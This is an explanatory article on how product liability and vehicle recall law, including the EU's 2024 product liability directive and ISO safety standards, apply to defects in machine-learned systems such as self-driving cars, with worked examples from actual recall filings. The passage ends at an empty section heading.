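# Product liability and recalls when a defect was learned, not programmed

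## What product liability and recalls do, and what learned behavior is

Product liability law lets people claim compensation from the maker of a defective product that has injured them. A recall is a maker's formal campaign to repair, replace or withdraw products that have a safety defect. Both developed around goods with faults in a part, a material or a design drawing, and both now cover software as well. Older software follows rules that a programmer wrote, but a growing share of software relies on learned behavior, which comes from a model whose internal numbers were set by training on data. After an accident with a learned system, an investigator may find no faulty parts and no code that failed to run as its programmers intended.

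### Two injuries

In 2021 Kia's American arm began to receive complaints that the motorized sliding doors of its Carnival minivan had injured children. The doors reverse only if an obstacle pushes back with a certain minimum force. Some owners alleged that reversing them took far too much force, according to *Power Sliding Door Auto Reverse Failure* (2023), the closing summary of an investigation by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator.

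An investigator can measure many things about such a door. Kia's *Basis of Safety Defect Determination* reports that Kia and its outside engineers examined x-rays of the door sensors, checked their electrical resistance, recorded door speed, pinch force and reversal force, and closed the doors on a prosthetic child's arm. They found that the doors worked as designed and were comparable to those of rival minivans. Kia (2023) told its dealers that it had found no cause in design or manufacture and suspected that customers had not noticed the doors closing. It still recalled 51,568 vehicles, and the new software added warning chimes and slowed the door as it neared the latch. Nobody established that the force threshold was wrong, but the dispute was over a number that engineers had chosen, and anyone could test what a lower one would do.

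The other injury happened in San Francisco on June 3, 2022. A driverless car run by Cruise, then General Motors' self-driving company, was turning left across oncoming traffic. An oncoming vehicle was approaching at about 40 mph in a lane reserved for buses and right turns, where the limit was 25. The Cruise software predicted that the vehicle would turn right, into the Cruise car's path, and braked hard. The vehicle went straight and struck the Cruise car's rear right side. Two people were hurt, as Shepardson (2022) reported for Reuters.

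Here an investigator can recover the sensor recordings, the prediction, the brake command and the software version. The reason for the prediction is harder to recover. US recall reports have a field for the cause of the defect, and Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22E-072* (2022) lists it as "NR", not reported. The remedy was a new software release that improved prediction "in various ways". Cruise determined that the new version would have chosen a different path and avoided the crash, but that does not identify what was wrong with the old one.

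Cruise's explanation for a later recall, over unexpected hard braking, was even vaguer. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2024) quotes the company listing three different failures as alternatives: the system might mispredict the path of road users close behind, lose sensor precision because they were so close, or react wrongly to something ahead.

Cruise did not state in its 2022 filing which parts of the software it had trained and which it had written. But developers commonly use trained models to predict what other road users will do, and Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, describes doing so in *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025). If a model had learned to expect a turn from a car in a turning lane, no engineer would have needed to write that expectation down. The expectation was also sensible, since the police put most of the fault on the other driver and Cruise counted one such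 incident in more than 123,560 driverless left turns of this kind.

### Compensation and recall are separate systems

Product liability compensates people for harm that has already happened. An injured person sues the maker, and a court decides whether the maker must pay. In the United States, these suits fall mostly under state tort law, the law of civil wrongs. In the European Union, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) governs liability for products placed on the market from December 9, 2026, and entitles any natural person who suffers damage from a defective product to compensation. A judgment does not directly affect other copies of the product still in use.

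Recall deals with those copies. NHTSA's *Motor Vehicle Safety Defects and Recalls* explains the American vehicle recall system to car owners. A maker that discovers a safety defect must notify the agency and the owners and remedy the problem free of charge, by repair, replacement or refund. Makers start most recalls themselves. The agency can also investigate and order one, and if the maker contests the order in court, the agency has to prove that the defect exists and is related to safety. No set number of complaints triggers an investigation. The maker's duty is the same whether the problem is mechanical, electrical or "governed by software", as NHTSA put it in a consumer alert.

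A recall does not require an injury. In Phoenix on December 11, 2023, a Waymo car touched a pickup that a tow truck was pulling backwards and at an angle. The tow truck drove on, and a few minutes later a second Waymo car touched the same pickup. Both contacts were at low relative speed and nobody was hurt. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) covers 444 driving systems that might mispredict the motion of a vehicle towed in this position. When Waymo filed the report on February 16, 2024, it had already replaced the software in every affected car, finishing on January 12. It owned all the cars, so it had no customers to notify. Waymo's later *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) concerns cars that might slow but not stop for a flooded lane on faster roads.

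Product liability and recalls can treat the same event differently. In a lawsuit over the Cruise collision, the speeding driver's share of the blame would matter a great deal. It did not prevent a recall, because a recall depends on whether the remaining cars pose a risk. Under the US statute, a recall does not remove anyone's right to sue, and its remedies are in addition to any others the law provides. In the EU, courts consider any recall as one of several circumstances when deciding whether the product was defective.

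"Defect" means different things in liability law and recall law. In liability law, a product is defective if it is less safe than the applicable legal test requires. The EU directive requires the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law demands, while American courts use other tests, which divide defects into categories. The US recall statute refers to a defect in "performance, construction, a component, or material", and NHTSA looks for a problem that poses an unreasonable risk and may exist across a group of vehicles of the same design or manufacture. "Performance" is the important word for learned systems because it lets a regulator act on what a car does without first finding a bad component.

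### What an injured person has to prove

One invented case illustrates the remaining legal terms. A delivery robot knocks down a pedestrian at a crossing, and the pedestrian sues the maker.

*Negligence* is a failure to take reasonable care. The pedestrian would have to show, for instance, that the maker never tested the robot at crossings although a careful company would have. Under *strict liability*, the maker pays if the robot was defective and the defect caused the injury, even if the maker was careful and tested the robot for years.

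*Causation* is the link between the defect and the harm. Suppose the robot was bad at detecting people in dark clothing, but the pedestrian wore bright yellow and the robot stopped in time. If the pedestrian then tripped over the curb, the maker owes nothing for the fall, even though the robot was defective, because the defect didn't cause it.

The *burden of proof* determines which side must establish a fact, and so which side loses if the evidence leaves it open. If nobody can tell whether the robot failed to detect the pedestrian or its brakes failed because the owner had tampered with them, a claimant who carries the burden may recover nothing. The EU directive requires the claimant to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. It eases this burden with presumptions, which are facts that a court takes as proved unless the other side disproves them.

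Strict liability spread partly because negligence had become so hard to prove against makers of complicated machines. *Liability Regimes in the Age of AI* (Fernández Llorca, Charisi and colleagues, 2022) recounts that history and argues that learned systems create a new problem of proof. A claimant no longer has to prove carelessness, but still has to prove a defect and a causal link, which are especially hard to show when the model is opaque. In the view of the researchers, who work at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, even an expert with the maker's full cooperation and access to the documentation, training data and logs would face serious technical difficulties. The paper predates the 2024 directive and so does not assess its presumptions, but it explains why legislators thought them necessary.

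### Training, weights and policies

In conventional software, a programmer writes out the steps. A program that predicts whether an oncoming car will turn might contain the rule "if the car is in a turn-only lane, expect a turn". Anyone who can read code can find that rule, dispute it and change it.

With a trained model, engineers instead collect recordings of oncoming cars, along with what each car did next. A toy version of the model might compute

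score = w₁ × speed + w₂ × lane type + w₃ × distance to the junction

and predict a turn whenever the score is high. The numbers w₁, w₂ and w₃ are the *weights*. They begin at more or less arbitrary values. *Training* is the process of running the model on the recordings, measuring the error E between its predictions and what really happened, and moving every weight a small step in the direction that reduces the error:

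new w = old w − η × (change in E per unit change in w)

where η sets the size of the step. The procedure repeats until the predictions stop improving. No person chooses the final values, though people choose nearly everything that leads to them, including which recordings to use, what counts as an error and when the result is good enough to ship.

An investigator could read the three-weight model and might notice that it relied too heavily on lane type. Models for real driving work in the same way but can have millions of weights or more, arranged in layers. An investigator who opened the file after a crash would find a very long list of numbers, hardly any of which correspond to something with a name.

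A *policy* is the learned mapping from what a system senses to what it does, such as braking in response to a particular scene. Developers often train policies by *reinforcement learning*, in which the model tries actions and receives rewards or penalties for the results. Waymo does this in simulation. It trains large "teacher" models, then transfers their abilities to smaller "student" models that fit on the car's computer.

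Few products rely entirely on learned behavior. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes a separate onboard layer that checks each path the driving model proposes against physical limits and traffic law, although that layer also uses AI. A failure can also involve both learned and non-learned parts. In May 2024 an empty Waymo car hit a wooden utility pole in a Phoenix alley. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), such a collision could happen only if the perception system had given the pole a low "damage score" and the map showed no hard road edge beside it. The remedy for the 672 affected systems changed both the software and the map, and calling either one *the* cause would be somewhat arbitrary.

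### Frozen models and continued learning

A *frozen model* does not change in use. The FDA, the US regulator of medicines and medical devices, calls it a "locked" model in its glossary and defines it as one that gives the same output each time it receives the same input. *Continued learning* is the opposite case: the product's behavior changes through its own use after sale, without a new release from the maker. (The FDA's similar term, continual learning, is broader and also takes in changes that a maker validates before putting them into effect.)

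Waymo describes updating its driver through new software releases, although its statement that the driver is "constantly getting better" and learns from its own experience sounds like a car that picks up habits on the road. Automated tools flag poor driving in the fleet's records, and the company creates better alternatives, retrains the models on them, and tests the result in simulation. The new version goes out to the cars only after an internal safety review finds no unreasonable risk. The recall filings fit this description, since Waymo and Cruise both identify the defective product by its software release. Medical devices have followed the same practice. Healthcare Dive reported in December 2024 that the AI devices then on the market were locked.

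For most vehicles on the road, "the product learned it" means that the maker trained the product and shipped it. The maker picked the data, approved the release, and can usually issue another. A company that can still update a product has a weaker legal claim that the product has left its control.

Every copy of a frozen model has the same weakness, though the model's behavior still isn't predictable, because no two street scenes are quite alike. The two Waymo cars in Phoenix encountered the same badly towed pickup minutes apart and made the same mistake, and Waymo reported that all 444 of its systems had the defect. A bad batch of steel may spoil one axle in a thousand, but a bad policy is in every car that runs the release, although most of those cars may never encounter the scene that exposes it.

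Products that keep learning after sale would not stay uniform. Two cleaning robots that left the factory identical might behave differently after a year in different homes, and the model a robot was running when it hurt someone might no longer exist by the time an expert examined the machine. The EU directive requires courts to consider a product's ability to keep learning after sale.

### Inside the product, or behind it

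In all of these cases the software is part of the product that did the harm, but a learned system can also cause injury without leaving the factory. For example, a camera system trained to spot cracks might pass a cracked brake disc, or an adaptive controller might gradually shift a welding robot's settings until the welds come out weak. The buyer receives an object with an ordinary physical flaw, which a laboratory can find with a microscope. This makes the injured driver's case easier, because there is a broken part to show the court. The maker has the harder job of working out which discs the camera wrongly passed, or when the welds began to weaken, to decide how many products to recall.

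## How defects arise in learned systems

Some unsafe driving comes from a rule that somebody wrote, and a maker can describe such a rule precisely in a recall. In January 2022 Tesla recalled 53,822 cars because its driver-assistance software, Full Self-Driving (Beta), could roll through intersections where every approach has a stop sign. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022) lists seven conditions for a "rolling stop". The driver had to have enabled the feature in the settings, the car had to be approaching an all-way stop at less than 5.6 mph, and every road into the intersection needed a speed limit of 30 mph or less. The car also needed good enough visibility and had to detect no relevant moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists. If any condition failed, the car came to a full stop.

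Tesla traced the feature to release 2020.40.4.10 of October 20, 2020, and used its release records to identify the affected cars. It estimated that 100% of them had the defect. After two meetings with NHTSA, it decided to disable the feature, starting with release 2021.44.30.15. Tesla knew of no crashes. The software had worked as its designers intended, so the problem was a design decision, which Tesla could reverse by switching off one feature.

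Even this feature may have depended partly on learned behavior. Developers commonly train models to detect cars and cyclists, and two of the seven conditions relied on such detection. If a car had rolled into the path of a cyclist it failed to detect, disabling rolling stops would not have fixed the detector. A recall of the same software a year later, covering 362,758 vehicles, was harder to trace to one feature. Fortune (2023) reported that the vehicles might go straight from a turn-only lane, fail to stop completely or exceed speed limits.

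### Gaps and errors in the training data

A trained model has no list of conditions to check, so an investigator has to ask how training could have produced the behavior, and the obvious place to start is the data. Training reduces the total error over all the examples. If only a few of a car maker's recordings show pedestrians at night, missing those pedestrians adds little to the total, and the model can score well but still be bad at finding people in the dark. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the chipmaker Qualcomm, discusses such incomplete datasets. Its examples include a dataset without night scenes for a car that will also drive at night, and a dataset with few images of obstacles at close range.

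Wrong labels can both cause a defect and hide it from testing. Suppose the people labeling images for a robot lawnmower mark toddlers sitting on the grass as garden ornaments. Training then pushes the model toward the same mistake, and if the same people label the test images, the test counts the mistake as a correct answer.

Gaps in the labels also limit how accurately anyone can test a model afterwards. In *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, Patel and Jung (2026) tested models that detect cars with lidar, a sensor that measures distance by laser. At one setting, 1,536 of the detections they had to count as wrong had little or no overlap with any labeled car and none with any other kind of labeled object. Some of these may have been real cars that the annotators had missed, but Patel and Jung did not measure how many.

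### An objective that trades safety away

In reinforcement learning, a defect can also enter through the reward. Gilbert, Dean and colleagues (2022) point out in *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* that a model may find the best policy for the specified reward and still miss the system's real purpose. A car's reward might combine measures such as lane position and fuel use, and somebody has to decide how much weight to give each.

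Take an invented warehouse cart that earns 1 point for every second it saves and loses 1,000 points if it hits a person. Passing the blind end of an aisle at full speed saves 2 seconds and carries a 1-in-1,000 risk of hitting someone. The expected reward for not slowing down is

2 − (1/1,000 × 1,000) = +1

so training favors full speed. With a penalty of 3,000 points the same sum comes to −1, and the cart learns to slow down. No engineer wrote a rule about blind corners. An engineer did choose the figure of 1,000, perhaps without thinking of corners at all.

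### Surroundings unlike the training data

Products also end up in situations that their makers never recorded. *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) suggests that this is a serious weakness of *end-to-end* driving models, in which a single trained model turns sensor data into a planned path. It tested seven learned driving models in a simulator on pairs of routes with the same location and traffic, but one route in each pair contained something new, such as an animal crossing the road in place of a pedestrian. Success rates were on average 22.8% lower on the changed routes. When a wall blocked the road, usually with a full-size picture of a road printed on it, the four strongest models' scores fell from nearly perfect to zero.

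Some of these failures occurred even when the model had correct information about the obstacle. One model correctly detected a vehicle blocking the road and still planned to drive into it at full speed. Another received the exact positions of all objects from the simulator, but its score still fell by 69.5% when trucks, vans or hay bales blocked the road. The success rate of a hand-written driving program that also received information from the simulator fell by less than 2%. This comparison favors the program because the researchers had extended it to handle the new scenarios. They did this by writing the missing rules, which nobody can do directly with a learned model's weights. The researchers do not claim that their results carry over to real roads.

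A maker may overlook this weakness if its test data are too much like its training data. Poh, Rösch and Stiller (2026), in *Don't Test Where You Trained*, measured the problem in NAVSIM, a widely used benchmark for end-to-end driving models. They found that 89.6% of its test scenes were within 4 meters of a training scene. They retrained three sensor-based models on data that kept training and test places apart, then compared the old and new versions on 7,941 scenes that neither had trained on. The new versions scored 3.4 to 6.1 points lower out of 100. For the model with the largest drop, the gap was 6.9 points in places where the old version had trained and 0.7 points elsewhere. Two of the old models also drew road layouts that no camera could see, apparently from memory.

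Researchers disagree about how much such memory matters. Löwens and colleagues removed Pittsburgh from one model's training data and found no drop in performance on a benchmark with partly re-rendered scenes. Poh and colleagues did the same with two models on original recordings and found a loss of about 11 points in Pittsburgh, compared with less than one point in the other cities. A model with no sensors also lost 3.3 points in Pittsburgh, so memory of the streets cannot explain the whole loss. *Driving on Memory* (2026) describes a more basic problem with an older benchmark, nuScenes, which contained many simple driving scenes, and on which a planner that could not see the road did well.

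### Learned models joined to written rules

A system that combines learned models with written rules can fail even if each part looks reasonable. A common rule discards any detection for which the model's uncertainty is above a cutoff, so that the car doesn't brake for objects that aren't there. Patel and Jung chose this cutoff in clear weather and then used it unchanged in rain. Wrong detections made up an average of 9% of the accepted detections in each frame in clear weather and 17% in rain.

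In the rain, the model was still about as good at telling right detections from wrong ones, so checking that ability alone would not have revealed the problem. But it made more wrong detections, and they were spread differently over the frames. The rainy recordings also came from different places with different traffic, so rain may not have been the cause. A stricter cutoff can repair the problem, but it also discards real cars. The cutoffs that met a 1% limit after a change of condition discarded at least 71% of the correct detections.

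### New releases and learning after sale

A new release can damage behavior that used to be safe, because retraining changes weights that many behaviors share. For example, a robot lawnmower retrained to steer around garden hoses may stop less reliably for small dogs. The damage can also be local. In the Pittsburgh experiment, a change in the training data made driving much worse in one city but hardly affected it in the others.

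Replacing a model can also make the written rules around it less effective. Patel and Jung applied a cutoff chosen for one detector to a second detector, which they had trained on other data from a different sensor. The cutoff let through about 25% of the second detector's wrong detections, compared with 8% of the first's, even though the second detector's uncertainty values were better at separating correct detections from wrong ones. A maker that installs a new detector without adjusting the cutoff could have the same problem.

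A system that keeps learning can drift in its behavior without any new release. For example, a cruise control might start with a gap of 2 seconds to the car ahead and shorten it by 2% each time the driver accelerates to close up. After 35 such corrections the gap is 2 × 0.98³⁵, or about 1 second, which no engineer approved. A frozen model can't drift like this, but the world around it can change, for instance when a new type of scooter becomes popular. Abbaspour and colleagues recommend that makers watch for inputs unlike the training data and for changes in the model's confidence.

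### How an average hides a defect

A cracked axle is a state of one part, and an inspector can find it while the car is parked. Many learned defects are failure rates, which show up only over many encounters. Suppose a car's detector misses 1 pedestrian in 1,000 overall but 1 in 50 when a low sun reflects off a wet road, and suppose 1% of its encounters with pedestrians happen in that light. A million encounters would then look like this:

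| Condition | Encounters | Misses | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low sun on a wet road | 10,000 | 200 | 1 in 50 |
| Everything else | 990,000 | 800 | about 1 in 1,240 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |

The 1 percent of encounters that happen in low sun produce a fifth of the misses, but the total doesn't show this. The overall rate can improve while the defect gets worse. If a new release halves the misses in ordinary conditions to 400 and doubles those in low sun to 400, the overall miss rate falls from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,250, while the rate in low sun rises from 1 in 50 to 1 in 25.

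Real results show the same pattern. In the comparison by Poh and colleagues, one model's average score fell from 87.5 to 81.4 in unfamiliar places, mostly because the share of scenes with a score of zero rose from 5.4% to 10.6%. The average for the remaining scenes fell by only 1.4 points. Errors also differ in severity. *When and How Severely* (2026) notes that two kinds of sensor disturbance can cause the same average error in a car's path but carry different risks if one causes severe failures more often.

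Ordinary testing can easily miss the low-sun defect. A random sample of 10,000 encounters would include about 100 in that light, and the chance that the detector gets through all 100 without a miss is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%. Showing with 95% confidence that the miss rate in low sun is no higher than 1 in 1,000 takes at least n encounters without a single miss, where

(1 − 1/1,000)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

which gives n = 2,995. At 1% of all encounters, a maker would have to record roughly 300,000 to collect that many by chance.

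The encounters must also be independent. Successive frames of the same pedestrian are not, so an expert witness who counts frames can make weak evidence look strong. Patel and Jung could decide whether a cutoff still met its limit in 168 of 240 comparisons when they treated every frame as independent, but in only 5 when they counted whole recordings.

Because every copy of a frozen model has the same miss rate, the danger is much easier to see across a fleet than in one car. A car that encounters ten pedestrians a year in low sun would miss one about every five years, so a fleet of 100,000 such cars would have 20,000 misses a year. Most of these might be harmless, since the car may detect the pedestrian a moment later. Inspecting one owner's car or replacing its camera would not fix the model that causes them.

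A regulator could describe the defect by saying that vehicles with this release may fail to detect pedestrians when a low sun reflects off a wet road. The defect would affect all of these vehicles, as the rolling stop did, even though each car still detects 98% of pedestrians in that light. A court could compare the miss rate in low sun with the rate in other conditions, which would also help with causation. At the ordinary rate, 10,000 encounters in low sun would produce about 8 misses instead of 200. If nothing else differs between the two groups of encounters, the weakness accounts for about 96% of the misses in that light.

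The maker could fairly reply that every detector has a worst condition, and that anyone who divides the data finely enough will find a terrible failure rate somewhere by chance. The claim of a defect is much stronger if there is a physical reason for the detector to do worse in that condition, if someone could have named the condition before seeing the results, and if the data include enough independent encounters.

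### Safety standards for products that work as designed

Anyone could compare a Tesla's behavior at a stop sign with the seven written conditions for rolling through it. A trained detector may have no written specification for the behavior that failed. Its engineers wanted it to detect pedestrians, but probably nobody wrote down how often it was allowed to miss one in low sun on a wet road.

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) has published two documents on this problem for road vehicles. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), known as ISO 21448, covers hazards that arise from inadequate specification or performance, even when the electronics have no fault. Its introduction mentions machine learning. An older standard, ISO 26262, covers faults in electronic systems and, as ISO (2022) explains, assumes that the intended function is itself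 safe. ISO 21448 calls a circumstance that sets off the dangerous behavior, such as low sun, a *triggering condition*.

The standard allows some *residual risk*, the risk that remains after all safety measures. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) summarizes its requirements. The maker sets criteria for how much residual risk is acceptable and tests the hazardous scenarios it knows about. It must then show that the risk from scenarios it has not thought of also meets the criteria. After release, it must monitor the vehicles, partly to check whether its estimate was right.

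ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), or ISO/PAS 8800, extends both standards to AI and covers training data in detail. According to Abbaspour and colleagues, it lists accuracy, representativeness, completeness and independence among the properties of a safe dataset. Completeness means that the data cover the conditions in which the car will operate, including safety-critical scenarios. Independence means that information does not leak between training and test data, as it can when both come from the same streets. The overlap in NAVSIM is a leak of this kind. Patel and Jung note that if an AI system meets its safety requirements for only some of its possible inputs, the maker must identify that limit and report it to the engineers responsible for the larger system. This rule would apply to the low-sun weakness only if someone had found it.

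A maker can satisfy a data requirement without making the car safe. One sample requirement from Abbaspour and colleagues calls for at least 10,000 images, all annotated. A set of 10,000 annotated daylight images would meet it, and the lack of night images would violate only a separate requirement for completeness.

ISO/PAS 8800 also doesn't specify how safe a system must be. Its introduction states that detailed requirements for reaching an acceptably low residual risk are not possible because AI systems vary so much and the technology changes so fast. The document instead calls for a safety argument specific to each project. ISO has since begun to plan a series of standards to develop the document further. The second part, ISO's *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2* (2026), was still a proposal in March 2026 and would set general requirements for all AI technologies.

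*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) criticizes ISO/PAS 8800 for assuming that somebody has already translated the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into permitted error rates for the AI component. The paper argues that existing standards do not provide that translation for cars that drive themselves but may ask a human to take over. The maker therefore has to work out and defend its own limits, such as how many pedestrians the detector may miss in low sun.

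## How EU law decides whether a learned system is defective

EU liability law doesn't set a permitted miss rate either, and a maker can't settle whether its product is defective by pointing to its own targets. Member states have to write the European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (Directive (EU) 2024/2853) into national law, and Article 3 bars them from being stricter or more lenient except where the directive allows it. Only the articles are binding, but the numbered recitals before them help courts interpret them. The recitals are especially useful here because they discuss AI directly, while the articles refer only to a product's ability "to continue to learn".

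### Software as a product, and the harm that counts

Article 4 defines a product as any movable item and includes electricity, raw materials, software and digital files that control manufacturing machines. It does not define software. The notes to Germany's bill, the Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), describe this omission as leaving room for future technology. Under recital 13, an AI system is a product whether it runs on a device, in the cloud or as a subscription service, and its provider counts as a manufacturer.

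The same recital excludes information, such as the content of an e-book or "the mere source code of software". The directive doesn't mention model weights, so it is unclear whether a file of them counts as information or software. Like source code, the file does nothing until a program loads it. The question will rarely matter to an injured person, because weights cause harm only as part of a working system, which is plainly software.

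The directive also exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. If a company builds such a model into a robot it sells, the company, rather than the volunteers who made the model, is liable for the model's defects.

Some robots send camera images to a remote server, where a larger model decides what to do. The directive calls this remote processing a *related service*, and treats it as a component, if the product could not perform one of its functions without it. The German government gives the example of a driverless car that crashes because its traffic-data service suddenly fails. If the carmaker agreed to the connection, both the carmaker and the service provider are liable.

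Article 6 limits compensation to death and personal injury (including medically recognized psychological harm), damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data. It excludes the defective product itself, property used only for work, and data with any professional use. If a home robot crushes a laptop that a guest uses for both work and private life, the maker owes compensation for the laptop but not for the work files or for private files that the guest can restore from a backup at no cost. Compensation for pain and suffering depends on national law.

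According to recital 24, purely financial loss, invasion of privacy and discrimination do not trigger liability on their own. A badly trained model that ranks job applicants or sets credit limits will therefore usually fall outside the directive. For harm that does count, the new rules abolish both the deductible for property damage, which Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, puts at €500, and Germany's cap on a maker's total liability for injuries.

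### The safety people may expect

Under Article 7(1), a product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that EU or national law requires. These expectations are those of the public at large and concern only safety. For example, a robot vacuum may be defective if it trips people on the stairs, but not merely because it leaves dust behind.

This definition suits learned systems because it concerns what the product does, so a claimant doesn't have to identify the weights or training images responsible. One example is the car whose pedestrian detector is weak in low sun. People foreseeably drive in such light, and under recital 31 a warning in the manual could not make an otherwise defective car safe. But the public can't expect a detector that never misses anyone, and the directive does not specify a standard of comparison. A court might compare the car with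 an attentive human driver or with rival systems, and the result could depend on that choice.

Article 7(2) lists nine kinds of circumstance that a court must take into account, along with anything else relevant. Six of them apply to learned systems in fairly familiar ways:

| Circumstance | Example with a learned system |
|---|---|
| Presentation, design and instructions | Advertising that promises full autonomy raises the safety people may expect |
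| Reasonably foreseeable use | Inattentive users and children are foreseeable, even if the training data contain none |
| Other products used with it | A smart-home hub sends a robot a wrong signal that a door is closed |
| Safety and cybersecurity requirements | An attacker can replace the model because the maker left the update channel open |
| Needs of the intended users | A care robot works among people who fall easily |
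| A purpose of preventing damage | An emergency braking system fails to brake |

The other circumstances are continued learning, the time at which the maker gave up control, and recalls.

### Products that keep learning

Under Article 7(2)(c), a court must consider how any ability to keep learning or acquire new features after sale affects the product. The phrase "acquire new features" is broad enough to include a frozen model that the maker replaces with a new release.

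In recital 32, the European Parliament and Council reason that people may legitimately expect developers to design software and algorithms to prevent hazardous behavior. A maker that designs a product "with the ability to develop unexpected behaviour" should therefore remain liable when that behavior causes harm.

Under the articles, a product's continued learning is one of several circumstances used to decide whether it is defective, and the claimant still has to prove a defect. The recital, read literally, would go further and hold the maker liable for any harm from unexpected behavior. The more defensible reading of the recital is that a maker can't excuse dangerous behavior by saying that the product learned it on its own.

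The limits the maker placed on learning then matter. A robot vacuum might learn which rooms get dirty first but have a fixed top speed near people. If the maker let the robot adjust that speed too, a claimant could argue that the product was unsafe when it left the factory, before it had learned anything. Describing the defect this way also affects the maker's defenses.

### When control ends

A court normally judges a product by the safety people could expect when the maker first supplied it. If the maker keeps control of the product after that, the court instead uses the time when the product left the maker's control, under Article 7(2)(e).

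Under Article 4(5), a maker has *manufacturer's control* if it supplies or authorizes a component, an update or another modification. It also has control if it can supply updates, itself or through another company, even if it never does. A carmaker that can install new software remotely therefore keeps control for years after the sale.

If the maker could still update the car on the day of an accident, the car had not yet left the maker's control. The directive does not specify which date applies in that case, but the natural reading is that the court considers expectations up to the accident. A pedestrian detector that was good enough in 2027 might then be defective by 2031 if the public had come to expect much better detection.

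### Recalls and better versions

Article 7(3) limits that reading. A product is not defective "for the sole reason" that a better product or an update exists or comes out later. Companies often retrain their models, and each release is usually better than the last at something. If every improvement proved the previous release defective, a maker would have a reason to delay safety improvements while a lawsuit was pending.

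The word "sole" lets a court consider the new version together with other evidence. An EU court could not find Cruise's old software defective solely because Cruise determined that the new version would have avoided the 2022 collision. But it could treat that determination as evidence that safer behavior was achievable, and weigh it with test results or earlier complaints about the old version.

A recall is also relevant evidence under Article 7(2)(g), but recital 34 rules out presuming a defect from it. This makes sense, because makers sometimes recall products without accepting that anything was wrong, as Kia did. A recall of a learned system may be more informative if the filing names the software release and the situation in which it fails. A person injured in that situation by a product running that release would have strong evidence. The list in Article 7(2) is open-ended, so the evidence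 could include a recall in the United States.

### The defense that the defect came later

Article 11 lists the defenses, which the maker has to prove. One applies if the defect probably did not exist when the maker placed the product on the market. It protects a company whose sound brake disc cracks because a mechanic installed it badly. It would also suit the maker of a robot that learned a dangerous behavior after leaving the factory.

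Article 11(2) removes this defense if the defect is due to any of the following within the manufacturer's control: a related service, software (including updates), a lack of updates necessary to maintain safety, or a substantial modification. Recital 50 mentions machine-learning algorithms among the sources of later defects for which the maker remains liable. A maker that can still update its robots therefore can't escape liability by showing that a robot learned the defective behavior after sale.

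The rule on missing updates is harder to apply. Suppose a car's frozen detector recognized every common vehicle in 2027 but often misses a new type of scooter that became popular in 2030. Under Recital 51, the directive does not oblige anyone to supply updates. Even so, a maker that could have supplied a necessary update can't argue that the defect is new.

Article 11 refers generally to updates "necessary to maintain safety". The maker might argue that the rule should not cover a change in traffic because recital 51 is mainly about cybersecurity, but a court is more likely to follow the article than the recital.

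### The defense that nobody could have found the defect

Under the *development risk defense*, a maker also escapes liability if the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. Recital 52 sets the standard as the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time, not what the maker actually knew.

For learned behavior, the result depends on what has to be discoverable. A maker would say the specific behavior has to be. Nobody could have read from a robot's weights in 2027 that it would later learn to cut across the top of a particular staircase, and no known test lists everything a learning system might do.

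A claimant would answer that the defect is the robot's ability to learn unsafe routes without any limit. Gilbert and colleagues had already warned of badly specified rewards in 2022. The claimant could add that engineers could have discovered the defect without predicting it from the weights, if the methods of 2027 allowed them to provoke the behavior in a simulated house with a person on the landing.

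The claimant's reading fits the directive better. Unexpected behavior is by definition behavior the maker did not foresee, so the maker's reading would undo most of recital 32. Under the claimant's reading, the defense would still protect a maker whose model failed through a mechanism no researcher knew about and no available test could have revealed. The new directive is too recent for any EU court to have chosen between these readings.

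The relevant date is also slightly ambiguous. Article 11 refers to knowledge when the maker placed the product on the market "or" during its period of control, so a maker might try to rely on whichever was more favorable. Recital 52 mentions only the period of control, and the German bill uses the date control ended. Under those versions, a maker that can still update its robots has to keep up with research published after the sale.

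Article 18 lets member states exclude this defense. They may keep existing exclusions if they notify the European Commission by December 9, 2026. They may also introduce new ones for specific categories of products, if the exclusion is proportionate and serves the public interest. The Commission then has six months to give an opinion. The German bill keeps the defense except for defects that result from genetic engineering, so a robot maker could still use it in Germany.

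### When learning creates a new product

Some changes are so large that the law treats the result as a new product. Article 4(18) leaves the threshold for such a *substantial modification* to product safety rules where they set one. Otherwise, the modification must both change the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way that the maker's initial risk assessment did not foresee, and create a new hazard, change the nature of the hazard or increase the risk.

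Under recital 40, an update can have this effect, and so can the continuous learning of an AI system. The modified product then counts as newly supplied at the time of the change. One consequence is a new ten-year period, after which claims expire. (The period is 25 years for injuries whose symptoms emerge slowly.)

A robot that learns to open doors and go out into the street is more plausibly a new product than a robot vacuum that learns a quicker route around the sofa, since the vacuum's performance has hardly changed. Under the condition about the risk assessment, a dangerous change that the maker foresaw is not a substantial modification, but a maker that foresaw the danger can hardly argue that nobody could have discovered it.

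A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control, and then supplies it, becomes a manufacturer. The owner of a home robot would not normally become a manufacturer by teaching it new habits, because supply in this sense requires commercial activity.

### One model in a whole fleet

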